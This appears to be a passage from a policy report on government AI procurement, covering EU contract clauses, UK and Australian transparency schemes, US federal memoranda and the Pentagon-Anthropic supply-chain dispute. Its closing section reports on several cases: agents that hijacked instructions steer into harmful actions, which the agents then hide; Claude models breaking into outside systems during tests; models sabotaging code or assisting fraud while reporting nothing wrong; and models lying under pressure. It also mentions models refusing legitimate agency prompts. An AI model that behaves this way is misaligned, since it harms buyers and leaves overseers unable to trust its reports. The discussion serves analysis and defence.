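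Sanchez-Graells doubts that most public buyers can fill in these annexes. He expects them to cite a technical standard, negotiate the content with the vendor or ask bidders to propose their own levels. In each case, someone else decides how good the system has to be, so the buyer becomes a "rule-taker". He doesn't trust standards bodies to protect the public well enough. The few buyers with the skill to complete the annexes would probably have written similar terms anyway, while the others might wrongly believe that the template protects them.

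Part of this criticism dates from 2023, and the drafters have since changed some of the wording he objected to. For example, the logging clause no longer refers to the "state of the art". But the accuracy annex is still blank, and Slaughter and May agree that buyers and vendors have to supply much of the detail themselves. *Beyond the Buzzwords*, from EIPA, a European training institute for public officials, also asks how a buyer can turn the clauses into measurable requirements.

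The American lawyer Alex Wall is more positive in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. He treats the template as a set of terms from which buyers can pick those that fit their risks. He argues that even the light version may be too much for a tool that drafts marketing copy, while a company buying a system to forecast demand might want the accuracy terms and the high-risk version's formal check.

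A list of terms to choose from would have helped the city employees in Johnson and colleagues' study who didn't know what to ask vendors, because it could have taught them to ask for logs, signed test reports and a ban on reusing the city's data. Buyers are also less likely to overlook accuracy when a contract has a blank page headed "Levels of accuracy" than when it never mentions the subject. No template could supply one accuracy figure for every purchase, because an error rate that is tolerable in a tool for sorting parking complaints could be disastrous in one that assesses disability claims.

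Sanchez-Graells's criticism is therefore strongest for buyers that have nobody to fill in the annexes. He suggests a library of ready-made options for each annex, which would help these buyers more than further revisions to the clauses. He would also go much further and have an independent authority approve public purchases of AI.

Vendors may prefer to meet the clauses with what they already have. Wall suggests that a vendor could show good quality management by agreeing to keep its certificate under ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. That would save the vendor work, but the buyer would again be relying on a certificate about procedures.

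### What the postponement of the AI Act changes

The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* quotes the commentary on the clauses as saying they should apply "until the AI Act is fully applicable". The Act's high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and public benefits were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved those duties to 2 December 2027. It moved the high-risk duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, to 2 August 2028.

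The postponement doesn't weaken a signed contract, because the vendor's duties come from the contract itself. It makes the clauses more useful to buyers, because for another 16 months a public body buying a benefits tool can't rely on the Act to make the vendor test it, document it and keep logs. The public body needs to put those duties in the contract.

But vendors now have more reason to refuse. In early 2026, a vendor that expected the same duties to become law within months lost little by accepting them early. Now it would bear the cost well before competitors that sell only to less demanding customers. The clauses don't let a vendor charge extra for the work unless the buyer agrees, so a vendor would probably raise its price instead. Slaughter and May had already doubted how far buyers could impose the light version, since it goes beyond what the Act requires for the systems it covers.

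A four-year contract signed in October 2026 would run for about 14 months before the earlier duties apply and nearly three years after. The buyer of such a system should therefore check that the contract obliges the vendor to adapt when the law changes. The buyer may also have to complete the annexes before the technical standards meant to fill them are ready.

### Who uses the clauses?

The group behind the clauses has translated them into all EU languages and invited public bodies to pilot them, according to the European Commission's *Procurement of AI* page. The group also asks users to report to Public Sector Tech Watch, an EU collection of examples of AI in the public sector. The collection had more than 900 entries by the time Inside Privacy wrote about the update, but they don't show how many contracts contain the clauses.

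Wall writes that the clauses are "rapidly becoming" a source of best practice for private companies. Wall also wrote the Oregon State Bar page that makes the same claim, so it isn't independent support. The law firms quoted on that page say that companies can adopt the clauses or may find them useful. Their statements show that lawyers recommend the clauses, which could well lead to wider use, but they don't show that many companies have put them in contracts.

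Even a count of the contracts that include the clauses would not show how much those contracts require of vendors, which matters more. A buyer can attach the clauses and leave the accuracy annex blank, and that contract would count the same as one with a demanding test.

### Britain's disclosure questions

The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement policy note, applies to central government departments, their executive agencies and other national public bodies. Councils may follow it if they like. It updates a note from 2023 without changing the policy, and offers three example questions that buyers can put to bidders:

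1. Has the bidder used AI to help write its bid, and has it checked the results for accuracy?
2. In which parts of the bid did it use AI, and has it checked them? This is an alternative way of asking the first question.
3. Will the bidder use AI in the product or service itself, and if so, how?

Two of the three questions are therefore about the bid. The main risk in the note is that a language model might invent a company's past projects or qualifications. The third question matters more for safety, because a buyer may not realise that it is buying AI. The note's example is a video-conferencing system that also transcribes or translates meetings. A department might compare the sound quality of rival products and never ask what happens to the transcripts. The note suggests contract terms that forbid the vendor from training AI on the transcripts without written approval.

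The UK government says buyers should not score the answers to these questions or consider them when assessing a bid. It wants buyers to use the answers to guide further checks and manage risks. Buyers may write and score other questions about AI, as long as the questions relate to the contract and the buyer explains the scoring in the tender documents.

In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the questions in the note's 2024 edition for asking for both too much and too little. A buyer that looks harder at bids written with AI might treat bidders unequally, when it should check every bid for false claims, however it was written. But if a bidder plans to use AI to deliver the service, Sanchez-Graells argues that the buyer has to evaluate this, since it affects how well the bidder will do the job.

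He is right about the third question. Suppose two firms bid to run a benefits helpline, one with trained staff and the other mostly with a chatbot. The buyer can't sensibly compare the bids without considering that difference. Under the note, the buyer can consider it by scoring other questions, but only if it already knows that it needs to.

Bidders have less reason to hide AI when the questions are unscored, because admitting to it loses them no marks. But a full answer also earns no more marks than a vague one. The three questions don't cover how the vendor tested the product, how often it makes mistakes or which developer's model it uses.

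### Records of the algorithms in use

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) applies after the purchase. It is a template that public bodies fill in for each algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed records in one place.

A record has two tiers. The first is a short description of the tool in plain language, with a contact address. The second is much longer, is meant for specialists and journalists, and covers who is responsible for the tool, whether an outside company supplied it, how staff use it in making decisions, what data and models it relies on, how it performs, what its risks are and how people can appeal.

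The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A chatbot on a tax website would qualify, but software for managing a department's own calendar normally wouldn't. Public bodies can leave out information they could withhold under freedom of information law, for instance to protect national security or commercial interests. Such exemptions are easy to defend for a fraud detector, since a detailed record could help people evade it. But a vendor's claim of confidentiality could also keep out the performance figures that a reader would most want.

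According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, the government published the standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory in 2025 for central departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies with some independence from ministers. The collection grew from 59 records in May 2025 to 125 by the time the article appeared in 2026. By the end of 2025, the government had published a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March that year, as it had committed to do.

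That is real progress for a scheme that started as voluntary, but the commitment left out the public bodies attached to departments, tools adopted after March 2025 and any tools that departments hadn't identified. If British departments lose track of new tools as the American cities did, some tools will have no record because the people who write the records don't know about them.

The article argues that transparency can help governments avoid controversies and improve public trust. It mentions the algorithm that estimated British pupils' exam grades in 2020, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that produced false welfare debts, and argues that secrecy made many such controversies worse. These cases show why people want to know how a government's tools work, but not that a published record would have prevented the harm. Someone would still have had to read it, spot the fault and persuade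 the government to act. Trust is also an imperfect measure of success, because an honest record of a bad tool should reduce trust in it.

### Missing statements in Australia

Australia has a similar policy, but its government bodies publish a general statement about their use of AI instead of a record for each tool. These statements became mandatory in February 2025. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney looked for them, and the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises the results. Very few statements had the clear, direct link recommended by the agency responsible for the policy. Some were detailed and informative, but others didn't meet the government's standard.

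The researchers also found no statement for 30 bodies that might fall under the policy. The responsible agency considers those bodies out of scope, so they may not have broken the rules, but the finding shows that outsiders can't easily tell who has to publish. The researchers recommend an explicit list of the bodies covered, one central place for the statements, and consequences for bodies that don't comply. They also want a stricter standard, because a body can currently comply without telling readers anything meaningful.

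Britain already publishes its records centrally, which makes them much easier to find but not necessarily informative. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheets are also easy to find, yet most of those that Kuehnert and colleagues scored gave few facts about performance.

The British and Australian disclosure duties also fall on the public body, not on the vendor:

| Scheme | Who has to act | What the vendor must give the buyer |
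|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Mainly the vendor, once the contract contains them | Tests, documents, logs and repairs, plus access for audits in the high-risk version |
| PPN 017 | Central government buyers, who decide whether to ask | An answer, if the tender asks for one |
| ATRS | The public body that uses the tool | Nothing, unless its contract requires it |
| Australian statements | The public body | Nothing, unless its contract requires it |

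A department can therefore have a duty to publish facts that only its vendor knows. If the vendor calls its accuracy figures proprietary, the department has to leave a gap in the record or fight over the contract. British buyers could solve this problem by copying one of the EU's optional clauses, which requires the vendor to keep supplying up-to-date technical documents and lets the buyer publish them in a register.

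### A council buys a benefits tool

Suppose an English council wants software to pick out housing benefit claims that may contain mistakes, so that an officer can check them before paying. The council handles 10,000 claims a year, and about 500 contain a serious error. It isn't bound by PPN 017, but it borrows the third question, which asks whether bidders will use AI. It also adds a scored question about how each product performed on real claims.

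One vendor reports 93% accuracy in a test of 10,000 claims. The tool flagged 1,000 claims, of which 400 contained errors and 600 were correct. It rightly left another 8,900 alone, so it classified 9,300 claims correctly. The council works out that a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 95%, because only 500 of the claims contained errors.

The council attaches the EU's high-risk clauses to its contract, because EU law treats tools that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. In Annex G, it requires the tool to find at least 80% of the claims with errors and flag no more than 7% of the correct ones. It also applies the 7% limit to disabled claimants separately. The council doesn't simply require "at least 90% accuracy", because both the vendor's tool and the useless one would pass.

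The council then uses its right to have the tool tested in its own environment, on last year's claims. The tool again finds 400 of the 500 errors, or 80%, and flags 600 of the 9,500 correct claims, or 6.3%. But disabled people made 1,900 of the correct claims, and the tool flags 240 of those, or 12.6%, compared with 4.7% for everyone else. The vendor has to fix this before delivery. Without the separate limit in the annex, the tool would have met both of the council's figures, and the council would have found it much harder to prove a breach.

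The council chooses to publish an ATRS record, though it doesn't have to. In the first tier, it explains that software helps choose which claims officers check, and gives an email address. In the second, it names the vendor, gives the test results for each group, states that an officer makes the final decision and explains how to appeal.

A disabled resident whose payment is three weeks late could learn from this record that the council uses such a tool, how often it wrongly flags claims like hers and where to complain. The record wouldn't show whether the tool had flagged her own claim. The council kept the optional clause on explanations in its contract, so if she asked, the council could get the main reasons for a flag from the vendor and pass them on to her. Those reasons might be a recent change of address and a rent figure that didn't match the landlord's.

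She can't use the clause herself, because she isn't a party to the contract and the vendor has to help only when the council asks. She also depends on the council choosing to publish a record. Without that record, she might blame the delay on a slow office and not think to ask about software.

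## How does the US federal government use its purchasing power?

The US government can tell every federal agency to use the same contract terms, whereas a council has to work out its own. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, issues these instructions as memorandums, two of which set the main rules for buying AI.

The first, M-25-22 of April 2025, covers AI purchases in general and replaced the previous administration's rules. It tells agencies to favour American AI, protect personal data, and stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission. It also suggests that agencies require vendors to disclose AI features they add during a contract, which would have helped the cities that found new AI in software they already had. The memorandum also requires independent evaluation of the AI that agencies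 buy, according to Hickok (2026) in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, an article on the legal site Lawfare.

### Truthful and neutral models

The second memorandum, M-26-04, is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). OMB's director issued it on 11 December 2025 to carry out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memorandum applies to large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind most chatbots. Every new contract for an LLM must require the vendor to follow two principles.

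The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model could therefore write a one-sided speech on tax for an official who wanted one, but it shouldn't slant its answer to a plain question about tax rates.

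Agencies must ask for four things in every tender for an LLM, and they can ask for more if the planned use calls for it. None of the items is about catastrophic risk, so the last column shows what an agency might still learn about that risk.

| Item | Required? | What the vendor provides | What it might reveal about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | The uses the developer considers appropriate and inappropriate | Whether the developer forbids work on weapons or cyberattacks |
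| Model, system or data card | Always | Often a summary of training, risks, safeguards and test scores | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities, if the developer included them |
| User resources | Always | Tutorials and guides | Very little |
| Feedback channel | Always | A way to report answers that break the two principles | Very little |
| Training and filters | If the agency asks | Standing instructions, blocked outputs, tests for bias, work done abroad | Which dangerous requests the filters block |
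| Evaluations | If the agency asks | Scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy | Very little |
| Controls for the agency | If the agency asks | Tools for adjusting the model, comparing outputs or citing sources | Very little |
| Changes by a reseller | If the agency asks | Filters, instructions or training that the reseller added | Whether the reseller changed the developer's safeguards |

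The memorandum advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also accepts that a reseller can supply only what the developer is willing to share. So when the federal government buys through a reseller, it has the same problem as a small city, despite its size.

The rules exempt national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops, though OMB encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable. They also don't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies don't have to apply the rules to models they get under a free open-source licence, but they should still check those models first.

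Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Contracts should also make the requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. A single slanted answer wouldn't be enough, because the vendor first gets a chance to fix the problem. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

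### The Department of Energy's clause

On 8 May 2026, eight weeks after the deadline, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers how to apply the memorandum. Its letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), contains a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

If the department buys a chatbot that answers questions about energy rules, the vendor promises under the clause that it used reasonable processes to make the answers factual, but not that the answers are right. The vendor must also document the chatbot's known weaknesses, test it for political and demographic bias, and check every year that it still complies. It must give advance notice of changes to the model or its safety policies that are likely to affect the answers.

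If the chatbot keeps misstating a rule, the vendor must take reasonable steps, at its own expense, to correct it. If the vendor doesn't fix a material breach by the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the chatbot's functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations, or end the contract. These remedies go well beyond what OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard terms give a buyer.

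The clause must also go into subcontracts at every level, so a small vendor may have to persuade the developer of its underlying model to accept it.

The letter also sets out steps for the department itself. Before most tenders, the office that wants the AI has to assess how the system would affect privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity and similar matters. The tender should set minimum accuracy levels, and the system must pass validation tests before anyone relies on it. If officials follow these instructions, they will avoid a weakness of the EU's model clauses, which leave the accuracy annex blank.

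### The government's case and its critics

The Energy Department says that neutral, nonpartisan AI maintains public trust and the credibility of institutions. This is a sensible argument, because someone who needs a federal benefit can't switch to another government the way a customer who dislikes a company's chatbot can switch to a competitor. The memorandum's approach also adds fairly little work, since it relies largely on documents that developers already write.

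Hickok supports the aim but thinks the rules won't achieve it. She objects mainly that vendors evaluate themselves. The memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for a card, so a vendor can meet the requirement with generic answers. Users' complaints about a model go to the vendor, which has an interest in downplaying them. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has campaigned for public registers of government AI and independent checks of vendors' claims.

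Some of this criticism is too strong. M-26-04 adds to M-25-22 instead of replacing it, so any duty in the earlier memorandum to evaluate AI independently should still apply. Agencies must also create their own process for users to report biased answers. The Energy Department's clause lets the government ask for the methods behind a vendor's bias tests as well as the results. But an agency that follows only the four minimum requirements will still have little evidence beyond the vendor's own claims.

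Her point about existing contracts is harder to answer, because most of the large developers already had federal contracts by the time OMB wrote the rules. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply its Grok models for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI had a $1 contract that ran until August 2026. At those prices, withholding payment would not put pressure on a vendor. A vendor might still care about losing access to federal users, but only if it believes the government will cut off that access. Hickok and other campaigners had told OMB that Grok produced conspiracy theories and repeated Holocaust denial talking points, and she reports that agencies kept expanding its use.

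### Does a system card satisfy the rule by accident?

Suppose a developer publishes a 100-page system card with 60 pages on pathogens and cyberattacks and one paragraph on political bias. A vendor can satisfy the second requirement by giving this card to an agency. The agency then has far better evidence about catastrophic risk than most city buyers get, although nobody asked for that evidence.

A five-page card that doesn't mention dangerous capabilities would also satisfy the requirement. The memorandum therefore gives developers a reason to have a card, but not to test for catastrophic risks before writing it. The officials who receive the longer card will be looking for bias, and they don't have to read the other 60 pages or reject a model because of what those pages contain.

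A vendor can apparently supply the kind of document the memorandum requires without addressing bias, the subject of the rule. Hickok notes that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

The Energy Department's clause goes somewhat further, probably also by accident. M-26-04 mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, only as a protection against bias. The department's clause requires vendors to describe any red-teaming they did before release if the government asks, and to document "known risks" without limiting them to bias. An official could use those words to request the results of a pathogen test. But the letter doesn't suggest doing so, and it doesn't yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories. Those laboratories include the ones that design nuclear weapons, and they have some of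 the people best able to understand the test results.

### The Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses"

The exemption for national security systems covers much of what the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, does with AI. In early 2026 the department had a dispute with Anthropic in which it wanted fewer restrictions from the company, rather than more assurances. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account of the dispute and treats most of the facts below as undisputed.

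The Pentagon had been using a government version of Anthropic's model, Claude, since March 2025. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and the highest FedRAMP authorisation, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

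In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording in every AI services contract. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later.

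The penalty went well beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Formal notices of the supply chain designation followed in early March. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for the whole government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using it.

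Most of the threat to Anthropic came from these wider measures. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue if the measures stayed in place. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

### Why did Anthropic refuse, and why did the Pentagon object?

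Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to run lethal weapons on their own. Anthropic said AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law wasn't enough. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

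According to the local radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two restrictions would have limited the Pentagon little, and the real disagreement was over who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Even a short delay while officials waited for an answer could matter in a war.

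Thayer (2026) makes a similar point about uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sides with the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of essential military AI keeping control over its lawful uses.

Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and that only written terms restricted the Pentagon's use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But Anthropic trains each new version, and the Pentagon feared that it might build in refusals before delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it, which should catch many such refusals, though no test can cover every request that might come up in a war.

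### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had made separate designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law guards against | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Someone denying, disrupting or manipulating the operation of the technology |
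| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In March, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her. In August, she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the first law didn't apply to a company that openly stated its limits, and that it didn't give Hegseth the power to order military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

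Lin based much of her reasoning on the government's own behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The government argued that these continuing talks showed it wasn't punishing speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin thought the talks showed instead that the government was still willing to negotiate a deal privately with a company it had publicly punished.

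In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In September, the court upheld the designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

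The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. But the two courts differ on free speech. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the appeals court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not to its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

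The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. The September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. No decision had appeared by 4 December.

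### Can a government buyer punish a safety commitment?

A government can stop buying from a developer whose limits it dislikes. Lin said so, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract. The September ruling also lets the Pentagon keep the developer's products out of other companies' work for the military. Lin's ruling bars the Pentagon from ordering those companies to cut all their ties with the developer, and from punishing the developer for speaking out. If both rulings stand, a developer that keeps its limits risks its defence business but should be able to keep its other customers.

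The two limits at issue are only partly about catastrophic risk. The limit on autonomous weapons rests on a claim that the model isn't reliable enough, which is close to a worry about losing control of AI. The limit on surveillance is mainly about civil liberties. Neither is meant to keep the model from helping someone make a pathogen, and the Pentagon didn't object to a safeguard of that kind.

But the majority's reasoning might apply to such a safeguard. Anthropic says in its petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the court read "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a product, so the law could reach every government contractor. A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses might refuse a military biodefence team with a lawful reason to ask. If the law is read that broadly, the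 Pentagon could call that refusal a supply chain risk too. It would still have to show a threat to national security, and it would more likely ask for a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention handled a similar problem much more calmly in 2025. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, so Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied or thought Anthropic had acted maliciously.

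Other developers have also seen that a refusal can lose them the government's business. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal just as the government was cutting Anthropic off. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", implying that they were cosmetic, though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

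Anthropic could afford to lose this buyer. It went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. A start-up that earned most of its revenue from the military would have found it much harder to keep the same commitment.

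## Where do buyers' concerns overlap with catastrophic risk?

When a developer fixes a problem its customers complain about, it may also reduce catastrophic risk, even if no one asked for that. How likely this is depends on the risk. The table gives a judgement for each of nine risks, and the reasons follow.

| Risk | Who bears the loss | Would the buyer notice during the contract? | Would the buyer's fix also reduce the large risk? |
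|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | The buyer and the people whose data leaks | Sometimes, often late | Hardly, and it can make misuse harder to detect |
| Wrong answers | The buyer and its customers | Usually | Hardly |
| Misuse by users | Mostly outsiders | Sometimes | Yes if the developer changes the model, hardly if the fix is a filter in one product |
| Hidden instructions that hijack an agent | The buyer and anyone the agent can affect | Often not | Partly |
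| Agents exceeding their authority | The buyer and outsiders | Usually, but after the damage | Yes, more than for any other risk here |
| Theft of model weights | The developer and society | Almost never | Partly |
| Help with biological weapons | Society | No | No, because the buyer has no problem to fix |
| Models that deceive their overseers | The buyer in small cases, society in large ones | Probably not | Only if the fix checks what the model did |
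| Automated AI research | Society | No | No, and it may speed the research up |

### Data leaks and wrong answers

When a bank's chatbot reveals customers' records, the bank may pay a fine and the customers may suffer fraud. One thorough fix is zero data retention, where the developer keeps no copy of the bank staff's prompts or the model's answers.

That fix can make serious misuse harder to catch. Someone planning a cyberattack could spread the work over many harmless-looking requests from several accounts, and the developer can connect those requests only if it has kept them. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model for this reason. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement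 for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a reversal less than three months later, though Anthropic describes the change as only an exemption for eligible customers.

Under the new arrangement, automated monitoring continues, but customers can keep the stored records in cloud systems they control. OpenAI is testing an alternative that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It isn't yet clear whether either system will catch as much misuse as a developer holding 30 days of data would.

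Wrong answers are the risk companies name most often, and buyers usually learn about them from customer complaints. A bank can have staff check its chatbot's answers or give the chatbot bank documents to quote from, but this improves only the bank's product. The bank can also switch to a more capable model, which will probably make fewer mistakes about mortgages but also contain more information about pathogens.

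### Misuse by users

A stranger might use a shop's chatbot to write scam emails. The victims bear most of the loss, and the shop may learn of the misuse only if someone reads the logs or posts a screenshot.

The shop can add a filter that blocks rude language and any request unrelated to its orders. The filter protects the shop's brand, but like the filters that copyright indemnities require, it works only in that one product.

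Developers' own filters do more, because they cover many customers and target more serious dangers. But they too can leave the dangerous capability in the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic's public Fable 5 and restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that Anthropic lifts in some areas for Mythos.

A fix is more likely to carry over if the developer trains the model itself to refuse. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on two tests, one that gave them harmful tasks to carry out as agents and one that used jailbreak prompts. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge (1 would be a perfect match). Some agreement is expected because both tests measure willingness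 to help with harm, but the result suggests that a model's tendency to refuse isn't limited to one kind of product.

### Agents that someone hijacks, or that go too far

An attacker can hide instructions in an email, web page or code file, and an AI agent that reads it may follow them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. A buyer could therefore suffer such an attack without knowing it.

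The competitors could see the agent's whole conversation beforehand, which real attackers usually can't, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. But even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of documents. If each hostile email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 would work is 63%.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 tests of agent safety, found that safety instructions typically cut unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10%. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what the agent can do and keep outside text away from the part of the system that decides on actions. Such limits would also help in a much larger attack, because an email agent that can't transfer money can't do so for a thief who attacks many companies at once.

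Buyers are more likely to notice when an agent exceeds its authority, even if they find out only when an unwanted order arrives. They want permission limits, human approval for important steps, and software that blocks dangerous actions. There is direct evidence that safeguards built for commercial products also work against more dangerous behaviour. In the incidents that came to light in summer 2026, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests that ran without the safeguards Anthropic ships to customers. Anthropic later reviewed the three main incidents and found that the software that blocks dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, its programming agent, would have stopped two of them, and that the cyber filters for Fable 5 would have stopped all three.

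This is a developer's retrospective test of its own products. The safeguards help only where the developer turns them on. Buyers can require these safeguards in the product they use, but they have no say over a developer's internal tests.

### Where buyers have little to complain about

Buyers press developers to control who can get into their systems, and some of those controls protect a model's weights as well as customer data. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the developer placed around it. But the theft doesn't make the buyer's chatbot work any worse, so a buyer has no reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service that wants the model and not the buyer's records.

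Buyers have even less reason to complain that a model could help with biological weapons. They are more likely to complain about the safeguards against this, as happened when Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's prompts. Paying for more capable models can also increase the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than the much older GPT-2, because GPT-2 couldn't help design a weapon.

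Deception is harder to classify, because buyers care about it but may not detect it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A company that bought such an agent would suffer the loss while receiving reports that nothing was wrong.

More accurate models are not necessarily more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models in situations that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a press statement. They then asked the same models neutral questions to find out what they treated as true, and counted a lie when a model's statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

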